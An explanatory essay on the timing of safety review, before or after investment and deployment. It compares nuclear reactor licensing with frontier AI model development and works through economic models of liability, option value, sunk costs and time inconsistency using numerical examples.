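# The timing of safety review: before or after investment and deployment

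## The stages at which safety can be reviewed

A safety review is a formal judgement on whether a technology is safe enough to build, to use or to keep in use. Governments require such reviews for nuclear reactors, aircraft, medicines and factories that pollute the air. Since 2023, several governments have also asked for safety tests of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A review can take place while the project is still a plan, after the product exists but before anyone relies on it, or once it is in use. As the project advances, evidence about its safety accumulates and more money is invested in it. Later, more people would also lose something if it stopped.

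### Basic terms

*Ex ante review* is a safety decision required before an activity may begin, as when a regulator examines a reactor's design before the owner may build it. *Ex post control* is action taken after the activity has begun, such as a drug agency's withdrawal of a medicine because patients have suffered liver damage.

*Sunk cost* is money already spent or committed that no later decision can recover, such as the price of the electricity a training run has used. A *commitment point* is a step, such as pouring a reactor's foundations, after which stopping a project costs much more.

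A step is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier state of the world at a reasonable cost. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it cannot call back the copies. Sunk cost and irreversibility often occur separately. Publishing weights costs almost nothing, while an owner who abandons a half-built reactor may have lost billions of dollars without irradiating anything.

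A *hold point* is a stage that a project may not pass until a named party has confirmed that it meets stated criteria. For example, a regulator might forbid an operator to load fuel until inspectors have accepted the results of the cooling tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, uses the term a little more loosely in *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, to cover any step at which the regulator requires additional information. This difference matters in practice because a demand for information stops a project only if the project must wait until the regulator accepts the answer.

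### A reactor and a model, stage by stage

A draft revision of the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026) divides the life of an installation into siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning, and lets a regulator place hold points within any stage. Fuel loading, first operation at low power and the rise to full power all happen during commissioning, when the operator tests the plant. In practice, crews may be testing one system while others are still installing the next, so the IAEA's *Construction for Nuclear Installations* says the end of construction is hard to define precisely, and advises operators to obtain an authorisation before each significant commissioning step.

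For a frontier model, the sequence usually begins with contracts for computing capacity. In pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the network predicts that data well. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching certain goals, such as a correct answer or a working program, and to penalise other behaviour. The developer's staff use the model before any public release, a stage called internal deployment. Selected customers get access next (limited release), then anyone who signs up (general release). Some developers also publish the weights, so outsiders can run and alter the model on their own machines.

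| Stage | What a reviewer knows about safety | What the owner has spent | What the owner can still undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor: site | Geology, flood risk, nearby population; little about the plant | Surveys and land | Almost everything; the land has other uses |
| Reactor: design | Calculated behaviour in normal running and in accidents | Engineering work, perhaps early orders for large parts | The drawings, at the price of more engineering |
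| Reactor: construction | Whether each part matches the design | By the end, most of the capital cost | Little without tearing out finished work |
| Reactor: fuel loading | Results of tests without a chain reaction | Nearly all the capital cost, plus the first fuel | The loading itself; fresh fuel is only weakly radioactive |
| Reactor: low power | First measurements of the working core | The same, plus the tests | Operation, but fuel and vessel are now radioactive |
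| Reactor: full power | Behaviour at full heat, then an operating record | The whole investment, with revenue coming in | Operation, but waste remains and customers need the electricity |
| Model: computing contracts | The planned scale of training and little else | Little cash at first, but large promises of payment | The choice of which model to train; many contracts allow no exit |
| Model: pretraining | Tests of unfinished versions, forecasts of the final one | Chip time for the run, after a larger bill for experiments | The run, which the developer can stop, and the weights, which it can delete |
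| Model: reinforcement learning | Tests of a working model that is still changing | More chip time, plus data and test environments | The latest changes, by going back to a saved version |
| Model: internal deployment | Behaviour in real work, with real tools | Nearly all the development cost | Staff access, but not what the model has already done |
| Model: limited release | Use and attempted misuse by chosen outsiders | The same, plus the cost of serving them | Access, with few customers affected |
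| Model: general release | Use and misuse on a mass scale | The same, plus marketing and much more serving | Access, at the expense of people and firms that depend on it |
| Model: publication of weights | Whatever outsiders choose to report | Almost nothing extra | Nothing, once others hold copies |

Nuclear plants and AI models differ most in how much a reviewer can learn about them early on. Engineers can use reactor physics to calculate a good deal about a plant before it is built, so a review of the design is informative. Nothing comparable exists for an AI model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment. Governments have therefore used the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for capability and risk. Regulators can use this measure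 to identify which projects deserve attention, but not to determine whether a particular model will help somebody build a weapon.

AI developers can also reuse more of their investment than reactor builders can. A reactor's concrete and steel serve one purpose in one place, while computing capacity can move from one model to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective investors that it runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If a regulator forbids a finished model, the developer loses its investment in the training run but can still use the chips for other work.

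A model loses value much faster than a reactor, though. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months in 2025, and Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (*Can AI companies become profitable?*, 2026) judge that a competitor had arguably overtaken it within three. A four-month review could use up most of such a model's life as a leading product. The same delay is under one per cent of a 40-year reactor licence, one of the IAEA's example terms, although interest on the construction loans makes the delay more expensive than that fraction suggests.

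A reactor becomes irreversibly changed at a predictable moment. The first chain reaction makes the fuel and vessel radioactive, and a regulator can put a hold point just before it. The clearest equivalent for a model is publication of its weights, which many developers never undertake. But a thief can achieve much the same result from the day the weights exist, and Belfield gives theft as one reason why governments cannot wait for evidence from deployment. A safety review at public release may therefore already be too late for one of the harms it is meant to prevent.

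### What training a frontier model costs

Developers rarely publish what a model cost, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the training run and the price of chip time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used to build AI, estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. It assumed 246 million chip-hours on the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, at a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, gave the same total.

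That agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both calculations start from the same estimate of chip-hours. Epoch AI derived that estimate from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up since the previous model. Estimates of the run's carbon emissions give some idea of how much such figures can vary. Epoch AI arrived at about 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tons.

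The choice of method can change a cost estimate as much as the inputs do. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compared estimates based on hardware costs with estimates based on cloud companies' historical rental prices, which were about twice as high on average. According to the paper, the rental prices probably overstate the true cost, since leading developers mostly own their chips or rent them on private terms. Estimates also differ in whether they include staff. In the same research, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 per cent of development cost to research and development staff and only 2 to 6 per cent to energy, while the Grok 4 figure excludes staff.

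It is clearer that training costs are rising than how high they are. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, or hundreds of millions of dollars. The data cover only some models, so a more expensive run may be missing.

The choice of what to count makes a much bigger difference. The final training run, which produces the released model, comes after many experiments, abandoned ideas and unreleased models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. The share was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese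 companies. The sample is only three companies and the error ranges are wide, but final runs accounted for a minority of the spending at all three.

Sevilla and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of GPT-5 and concluded that there was no clear-cut way to do it, because it is unclear whether to include failed experiments or the earlier reasoning models whose methods GPT-5 inherited. As an illustration, they counted everything OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before the release, which came to around $5 billion. That is ten times the Grok 4 estimate, but most of the difference is probably due to which costs were counted, not to the models themselves.

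Company spending totals are better evidenced but less informative about any one model. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use. Spending in the third quarter alone was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. About 80 per cent of the contracts by value are non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

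The claim that a refusal would waste "the cost of the model" is ambiguous, because that cost has several parts. If a reviewer refuses a finished model, the developer loses what it spent on the final training run, perhaps half a billion dollars, and the sales the model would have made. The developer has also already spent several billion dollars on research, but much of what the researchers learned carries over to the next model. It must pay for its computing contracts whatever the reviewer decides.

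### Timing, decision-maker and default

Arguments about "review before release" often confuse when a decision is made with who makes it and what happens if that person does nothing. A company that tests its own model before launch and a state that licenses each launch both act before release. But the company makes its own decision and the launch goes ahead unless it chooses to stop, whereas under licensing an official decides and the launch cannot go ahead until a licence is granted.

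Belfield's proposals for training runs all apply before training starts, but they differ in what happens if the regulator doesn't reply. The mildest requires a company to notify the government of a planned run. Later, the company might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe, and independent auditors might assess it. The strictest requires the regulator to approve the run in advance. Without a reply, a company can start training if it only had to notify the government, but not if it needs approval.

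Under the IAEA draft, national law should ensure that nuclear activities take place only after authorisation. The draft also encourages "pre-licensing", in which a regulator comments early on a site or a novel design, and states that these comments do not authorise anything. The owner learns of objections while the drawings are still cheap to change, and the regulator keeps its power to refuse.

Defaults also apply after approval. The same draft allows licences for a fixed period or a particular stage, as well as permanent licences that run until the regulator ends them. If the regulator does nothing, a fixed-term licence expires and a permanent one continues. The reactor remains after its licence expires, so the draft asks for a mechanism that keeps the operator responsible for safety.

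If a developer must wait for approval, a slow regulator delays the release, and a model that would lead the market for only a few months may lose most of its commercial value. If the developer can release the model unless the regulator objects by a deadline, a regulator that is too slow or understaffed to respond in time loses its chance to object and must then act against a product that people are already using.

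Under all of these arrangements, the reviewer's evidence improves only as the developer commits more money. A reviewer who rules before the computing contracts or the training run can stop a dangerous project before much money is spent, but knows little about the finished system and may block something harmless or approve something harmful. Test results are available once the model is finished, but by then the developer has spent the money and holds a product that loses value every month. This pressure to approve because of past investment is called momentum. Investors have the opposite worry, called hold-up, that the authority will change its demands or refuse approval once they can no longer get their money back. Earlier review eases both problems, though the reviewer has less evidence.

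## Reasons to review first and reasons to wait

A government can let firms sell a technology without reviewing it first and make them pay for any harm it causes, an arrangement called liability. Most consumer products in the United States go on sale this way, without a regulator's permission. The case for review before release therefore depends on where liability fails and on whether reviewers can learn enough to justify the delay.

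### Liability or prior approval

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. One is knowledge, since a firm usually understands its own product better than an official does, and liability gives the firm a reason to act on what it knows. A regulator who misjudges the risk will set a standard that is too strict or too lax. Another is administrative cost, which also tends to favour liability because courts deal only with products that have hurt somebody, while a regulator has to examine the harmless ones too.

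Firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may escape a lawsuit, and both possibilities usually favour regulation. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $10 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $9 billion. Some harms never reach a court, perhaps because the victims fall ill decades later or cannot tell whose product injured them. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that either tool could be better than the other, and that using both is generally better than using one alone.

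Frontier models fit his case for regulation fairly well. Damage from a biological weapon or a large cyberattack could exceed any developer's assets, and investigators may struggle to prove which model an attacker used. The administrative cost is manageable. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a small number of firms build these models, so regulators can keep track of them without a huge expansion of government. The case is weaker on knowledge, because a developer knows far more about its model than any official does, but a regulator can partly make up for that by requiring the developer to supply the evidence.

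### A worked comparison

Suppose a product will yield a benefit of 60 with probability 0.6 and cause a loss of 100 with probability 0.4. If it goes on sale without review and is never withdrawn, its expected value is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100, or −4. A review would reveal whether the product is beneficial or harmful, but the delay would cut the benefit to 54. The reviewer would approve the product only if it is beneficial, so reviewing first has an expected value of 0.6 × 54, or 32.4.

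The regulator could instead allow the product to be sold immediately and withdraw it if it proves harmful. If withdrawal is certain, this policy is worth 36 minus 0.4 times the loss suffered before withdrawal. Releasing first is better only if that loss is below 9, so the regulator has to withdraw a harmful product before it has done a tenth of the damage it could do.

Withdrawal may also fail, because a court blocks it or because copies of the product cannot be recovered. Suppose the product causes a loss of 5 before a successful withdrawal, and the full loss of 100 if withdrawal fails. If *w* is the probability that withdrawal succeeds, releasing first is worth −4 + 38*w*, which exceeds the 32.4 from reviewing first only if *w* is above about 96 per cent. The table gives the value of releasing first under other assumptions.

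| Loss before withdrawal | Withdrawal certain | 95% likely | 90% likely | 80% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 28 |
| 5 | 34 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 26.4 |
| 9 | 32.4 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 25.1 |
| 20 | 28 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 21.6 |

Only three of these sixteen cases favour releasing first, but that result depends on the example's high chance of harm and small loss from delay. If the chance of harm were 10 per cent, the expected loss from delay would be 5.4 (0.9 × 6). Releasing first, with a loss of 5 before withdrawal and a 90 per cent chance that withdrawal succeeds, would have an expected loss of only 1.45, so it would be the better choice.

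The example also assumes that the review never makes mistakes. If the reviewer missed one harmful product in ten and nobody could withdraw it later, reviewing first would be worth 28.4, less than the 30.2 from releasing first with a 90 per cent chance of withdrawal. If the regulator reviewed first and kept the same power to withdraw, the result would be worth about 31.8, more than either. An unreliable review is therefore a reason to add a power of withdrawal, but not necessarily to drop the review.

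Liability can sometimes lead a firm to do the same review without a regulator. Suppose the firm earns the whole benefit, nobody can withdraw the product, and the firm pays compensation for the harm. It will then choose to do the review unless it expects to pay less than 9 of the 100 in compensation. That could happen if its assets are below 9, or if victims would win compensation in fewer than 9 cases out of 100.

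A firm racing its rivals needs a stronger threat to make it wait for a review, because it may lose far more from a delay than society does. A rival can take its customers and give them much the same benefit. If the delay would halve the firm's gain from 60 to 30, the firm would skip the review unless it expected to pay at least 45, even though the delay would still reduce the public's gain of 60 by only 6. This matters for AI developers, whose models may lead the market for only a few months.

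### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers published in 1974 gave a general reason to wait before taking irreversible steps. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a planner could develop now or later but could never restore. If the planner will know more later, a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify developing today, because developing today gives up the chance to decide with better information. Economists call the worth of that chance *option value*. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

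In the worked example, if the probability of benefit rises from 0.6 to 0.7, releasing the product permanently has an expected value of 12, so the product would pass a simple comparison of average costs and benefits. Reviewing first is worth 37.8, so the planner loses 25.8 by deciding too early.

This argument holds only if information arrives while the project waits. David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), thought that for many technologies it would not. Early on, a society can change a technology easily but cannot foresee which changes will be needed. By the time the harm is obvious, firms and customers have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission considered its most serious problem to be the dust it raised from untarred roads, so a safety review at that time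 would have studied dust.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct and technologies whose faults show up quickly. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing advanced AI, describes the same dilemma for today's governments, which may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early and may lose the chance to act if they wait too long. The essay adds that with earlier technologies, governments had decades between a breakthrough and its wide use, while AI capabilities advance within months. It concludes that governments should now build the capacity to govern AI.

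Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator that can learn an activity's effects only by allowing it. The regulator can block the activity at the start. If the regulator allows it and the firm goes ahead, everyone learns its true effect on welfare after one period, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it at a known cost. The regulator should block the activity at the start only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. The regulator should therefore allow some activities that it expects to be harmful on average, provided the cost of undoing them is below that threshold.

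Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for going ahead in this model. If the possible outcomes are more spread out around the same average, the regulator gains more by finding out which one is true, because it can stop the bad ones. In the 1974 papers, greater uncertainty weakens the case for going ahead, because the planner learns by waiting and cannot undo the step.

For the original product, with its 40 per cent chance of harm, releasing first was better than a perfect review only if the chance of successful withdrawal was at least 96 per cent. If no review can tell the good product from the bad one, the only alternative to release is refusal, which is worth zero. Releasing first then requires only about an 11 per cent chance of successful withdrawal. Much of the disagreement about when to review AI models therefore depends on how much tests before release can reveal.

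The European Commission made a poor prediction when it approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. It judged that combining the two services was unlikely to be as technically straightforward as others had claimed. Ottaviani and Wickelgren report that Facebook later integrated them significantly, and that the Commission fined the company for supplying inaccurate information. The integration also made any later separation more costly. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a firm that fears reversal can deliberately make it expensive, which weakens the case for relying on control after launch.

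In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a regulator may also leave a harmful activity in place. If stopping it would cost 20 and prevent only 15 in further harm, stopping it makes things worse, even though the regulator should have blocked it at the start. Fear of a later reversal can keep a firm from starting a worthwhile project, which they call a chilling effect. A regulator may therefore want to promise restraint in advance.

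### When evidence keeps arriving

In practice, evidence arrives both before and after launch. Emeric Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018, revised 2021) modelled both phases in *Regulation with Experimentation*. Tests before launch cost money but harm nobody. After launch, use of the product reveals more about it at no separate testing cost, but users suffer if it is bad. Nobody directly observes whether the product is good, so the decision-maker updates the probability that it is from a noisy stream of results.

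The best policy for society has three thresholds. If the probability that the product is good falls low enough during testing, the developer should abandon it. If the probability rises high enough, the product should go on sale. After launch, the regulator should withdraw the product if the probability falls below a third threshold, which lies between the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are 20, 80 and 50 per cent. A product with a 60 per cent chance of being good is then not safe enough to launch, but should stay on sale if it has already launched.

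A regulator who tolerates a product it would not now approve may be acting sensibly. An unlaunched product can go through more tests without exposing the public, while one already on sale is producing benefits and evidence, and in this model withdrawal is permanent. The double standard looks like momentum, but it does not depend on the money already spent, and an outsider cannot prove bias just by pointing to it.

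Firms' incentives differ from society's. In the model, an unregulated firm launches its product at once and never withdraws it, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. The firm also captures only part of the benefit of a good product. A vaccine, for example, protects people who never bought it. Henry and colleagues found that the size of this uncaptured benefit largely determines which tools a government should use.

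If the firm captures the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one is enough to make it choose correctly. If much of the benefit goes to others, full liability leads the firm to give up testing too early, demand too much evidence before launch and withdraw the product too soon. The government should then make it pay less than the full damage.

Henry and colleagues compared a power to order withdrawal with a liability charge that would make the firm withdraw at the same point. Under the withdrawal power, the firm keeps testing longer before giving up, because it never has to pay damages. But if testing is cheap, the firm also launches on weaker evidence.

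The third tool is approval, in which the regulator sets the evidence needed both to launch a product and to keep it on sale. The firm still decides whether to keep paying for tests, and a demanding standard may discourage it from testing. When the benefit the firm does not capture is large, the best policy is to drop liability and set both standards somewhat lower than would otherwise be ideal. When that benefit is small, the regulator can keep both standards at their ideal level and use liability to stop firms from pursuing doubtful products for too long.

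The paper compares these results with real industries. Drugs, which have large benefits for public health, go through long trials and face little liability. Aircraft face a lighter approval process and more liability, and most other products face mainly liability. The match is suggestive but weak evidence, because it covers few industries and the ranking of their benefits rests on judgement. It also shows at most that regulators are lenient, not that they should be. The Boeing 737 MAX, the paper's main example of lenient approval, was certified 394 days after its first flight and later crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

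The model assumes that test results are public, that the regulator wants what is best for society and can commit in advance to the standards it will apply, and that every firm can pay its liability. A low approval standard relies on later evidence and action to catch mistakes, so the case for it would be weaker if a developer hid bad results or the regulator hesitated to withdraw a popular product.

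Ball's proposal for AI resembles the trade in this model. Developers could choose to have a private, government-authorised body certify their safety practices, and in return they would receive protection from liability when customers misuse their models. By Henry and colleagues' reasoning, that protection is worthwhile only if good models bring the public large benefits that developers cannot capture as profit. Nobody has measured those benefits well enough to tell whether the protection is worthwhile.

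### How fast to adopt a technology

A government may also have to choose how quickly to let a new technology spread through the whole economy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

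A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that a disaster is imminent, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by the value of the lost output and lasting damage. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more sectors should adopt the technology. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

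Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen and an average wait of 20 years if it will. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and that the damage is one to five times the sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

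Surprisingly, the better technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster progress means a worse disaster. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a few years' delay matters less. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with output, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

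Firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage to others. A different tax for each sector could correct this, but setting those taxes would require detailed knowledge. A simpler option is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and ban it in high-risk sectors until the danger looks smaller. This could improve on no regulation even when the government cannot tax each sector differently.

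Acemoglu and Lensman's central assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Society can therefore learn while it waits, as in Arrow and Fisher. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, since people can often recognise misuse before a technology is used everywhere, but they accept that early use might speed up learning. In that case, some sectors should try the technology sooner. Early use might also increase the danger, which would justify more caution.

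The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations and depend on very uncertain inputs. The 20 per cent risk, for example, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The model covers a whole technology over decades and does not include a developer who has already paid to build a particular product. It therefore supports caution about spreading AI into dangerous uses, but does not show whether a regulator should hold back one finished AI model for four months.

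The economist Joshua Gans disagrees with the emphasis on restrictions before launch. He finds that tools applied after launch, especially liability, do better in many scenarios, and argues that regulation should respond to information as it appears. But Shavell's conditions still apply, so liability cannot work if the harm is larger than the firm can pay for or if nobody can prove who caused it.

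### Who should look for the harm

The models so far include little explanation of why anyone would investigate a product that does not exist yet. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) address this question in *Regulation and responsible innovation*. In their model, a firm must divide limited resources between making the product work and finding out whether it is harmful. The more it devotes to safety research, the more likely it is to discover any harm and the less likely it is to finish the product. The regulator can investigate only after launch.

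Safety review is most efficient when whoever can do it more easily does most of the work. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that regulators should lead in aerospace, where innovation needs scarce capital and talent and the methods for judging harm are well established. They suggest that firms should lead in digital platforms, where regulators find harm hard to assess and diverting some staff does less damage to innovation. Frontier AI seems closest to their account of gene editing, in which review is hard for both sides, because AI developers have few researchers and little computing power to spare and governments lack expertise.

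They also found a conflict between good decisions after launch and good research before it. Suppose the law gives the regulator the fines, powers and budget that lead it to act efficiently once a product is on sale. The firm then has no reason to investigate the product's harm beforehand. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator will allow a product whose harm is unknown, so for the firm the only result of discovering harm is a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban a product whose harm is unknown, but if the firm proves how harmful it is, the fine takes all its profit.

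To make the firm investigate, lawmakers must accept some worse decisions later. They could let the regulator ban products without proof of harm even when the expected harm is small, or limit fines when the expected harm is large. Either change lets the firm benefit from evidence. This supports requiring developers to show a product's risks before selling it, although Figueroa and colleagues did not test such a requirement, because the regulator they studied never acts before launch.

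In a winner-take-all market, each competing firm does less safety research than a monopolist would, because moving researchers to safety weakens its position. The firms' combined safety research can still exceed the monopolist's, since several firms are doing it. That is more likely when luck largely decides who wins, because a firm then loses less by being careful.

Two simplifications limit how far the paper's results apply to AI. It concerns products that firms cannot easily modify, such as asbestos or tobacco, while an AI developer can retrain a model or add filters. Its main version also assumes that the product earns no profit and does no harm while the regulator investigates. In the worked comparison, the harm done before withdrawal was half of the case against releasing first. Setting that harm to zero makes control after launch look better than it may be.

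### What waiting costs

Delay also harms people, sometimes permanently, as when a patient dies waiting for a safe drug. Option value therefore applies to refusing a product as well as to releasing it when delay has irreversible effects. Henry and colleagues make this argument about COVID-19 vaccines, which benefited people beyond those vaccinated and allowed economies to reopen. In their model, it is better to approve such products earlier, learn more about them after launch and remove liability. Several governments promised vaccine makers legal protection.

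Review accounts for only part of the time it takes to bring a drug or medical device to market. Henry and colleagues cite an average of twelve years from a drug's first laboratory tests to approval in the United States, and three to seven years for medical devices. But those years include the research itself, much of which a careful company would do anyway. The public loses only what it would have gained during the extra time that review adds.

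Some evidence appears only with real use. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that clinical trials leave much unknown about a drug's long-term safety, which becomes clear only after many people have taken it. Another year of the same trials could delay the drug's benefits by a year and reveal little. A trial with a limited number of users can sometimes supply the missing evidence at less risk.

Review can also keep smaller companies out, because much of its cost is the same whatever the size of the product. In the worked comparison, a review fee of 5 would take less than a sixth of the 32.4 that reviewing first is worth. If both the benefit and the possible loss were a tenth as large, the same fee would exceed the project's entire value, and the firm would abandon it even though the product might be safe.

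For AI, Ball warns that this problem grows over time if regulators define a frontier model by a fixed threshold. Today's most advanced model soon becomes ordinary, so a threshold that covers only the largest developers now will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He also notes that developers change their models almost weekly. If each change needed approval, even a short review would make users wait for fixes that the developer had already finished. Ball would regulate the company and its safety practices instead of each model, which avoids repeated approvals but leaves officials no set point at which to refuse a particular model.

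## When money already spent should count

A reviewer may favour a project more once its owner has spent a lot of money on it. Sometimes this is what psychologists call the *sunk-cost effect*, the mistake of giving weight to money that nobody can recover. But sometimes the reviewer is right, because a finished project needs little more spending to deliver its benefits. Training or a change of reviewer might correct the mistake, but a careful reviewer will still approve some finished projects that they would have refused as plans.

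### What is left to pay

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, yields benefits of 130 and carries expected harm of 50. Before construction, a reviewer who weighs costs against benefits values it at 130 − 100 − 50 = −20 and rejects it. After construction, the 100 is spent whatever the reviewer decides. Running the plant is now worth 130 − 50 = 80 and refusing it is worth 0, so the same reviewer approves it.

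Both decisions are correct. Compared with never building the plant, society ends up 20 worse off if it runs and 100 worse off if it is closed. The answer changes well before the plant is complete. Once the owner has spent 20, finishing the plant costs another 80 and breaks even (130 − 80 − 50 = 0). After any further spending, the reviewer should favour completion, even if most of the money is unspent.

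*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes Thomas Edison reasoning this way about his lamp factory in the 1880s. The factory was running below capacity, and Edison could make 25 per cent more lamps by adding only 2 per cent to his costs. His associates disliked selling lamps for less than their full cost of production. But he had to pay for the factory anyway, and the extra lamps sold in Europe for much more than they added to his costs.

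The next table shows how the plant's value depends on the expected harm.

| Expected harm | Value before construction | Value after construction | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +10 | +110 | Approve at both times |
| 50 | −20 | +80 | Refuse before, approve after |
| 120 | −90 | +10 | Refuse before, approve after |
| 140 | −110 | −10 | Refuse at both times |

The timing of a review changes the correct answer only if the expected harm is between 30 and 130, a range as wide as the sunk cost of 100. The sunk-cost effect can do damage only when the expected harm is above 130, where a reviewer might let a plant run at a net loss because closing it would "waste" the 100. Approving a finished plant is therefore evidence of bias only if its future harm exceeds its future benefits.

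The range is narrower if the owner can put the investment to another use. If the site and equipment would sell for 60, the owner can recover 60 when the plant is refused, so the reviewer should approve it only if the expected harm is below 70.

### A safety fix that gets more expensive

Waiting can also make safety too expensive. Suppose engineers know of a fix that prevents 40 of the 50 in expected harm. It costs 10 if they include it in the design and 60 if they have to tear out finished work. The table shows the case where the owner receives all the plant's benefits and pays for none of the harm.

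| Choice | Value to society | Owner's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |
| Build with the fix | +10 | +20 |
| Build without the fix and never add it | −20 | +30 |
| Build without the fix and add it later | −40 | −30 |

At the design stage, the reviewer should insist on the fix, which turns a project worth −20 into one worth 10. After construction, the fix would cost 60 and prevent only 40 of harm, so the reviewer should let the plant run without it. Society is then 30 worse off than with an early review, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

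A fixed safety standard avoids this change of mind. Suppose the law caps expected harm at 20, whatever it costs to comply. Without the fix, the plant's expected harm is 50, so it fails both at the design stage and after construction. With the fix, its expected harm is 10, so it passes at both times. Money spent on construction does not enter the calculation.

But ignoring cost has disadvantages. Under the standard, an owner who has already built the plant without the fix must spend 60 to prevent 40 of harm. The standard would also forbid a plant with benefits of 500 and the same cost and harm, even if no fix existed, and society would lose 350. It requires nothing of a plant with expected harm of 15, even if spending 1 would remove all of it.

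The result under the standard stays the same only as long as the estimate of harm does. An owner who can't argue about cost has a reason to dispute the estimate or ask for an exemption. New evidence can also justify a different result, as when tests show the finished plant is safer than expected from the drawings.

### Why a developer might build first

The owner in the example makes 10 more by leaving out the fix if the law allows construction before the safety decision and the reviewer later lets the plant run. An owner who can predict that decision has a reason to start building quickly and leave safety for later.

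This is an example of *time inconsistency*, in which a government makes the best plan it can and then has good reason to abandon it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built there, but once people have, the best policy is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people knew the government would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere. But they expect it to protect a settlement once one exists, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Kydland and Prescott noted that a law against building on the flood plain would prevent this.

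Their general argument has two periods. Let π₂ be the government's policy in the later period, x₁ and x₂ the decisions that private individuals and firms make in the earlier and later periods, and *S* the resulting welfare. A government that decides in the later period treats x₁ as fixed and chooses the π₂ that makes *S* as large as possible. A government that could bind itself in advance would also count this term:

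(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier private decision, multiplied by the effect of that decision on social welfare. In the plant example, x₁ is the owner's choice about the fix and π₂ is the rule for finished plants. The term is zero only if owners ignore the later rule or if their choice doesn't affect social welfare. Otherwise, deciding when the time comes usually gives a worse result than a plan the government could have made and kept.

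Kydland and Prescott stressed that even a policymaker who takes the whole future into account can do harm, because the earlier private decision has already been made and no longer responds to anything the policymaker does. Appointing wiser reviewers would therefore not solve the problem. The argument holds even if private firms can predict policy only in part.

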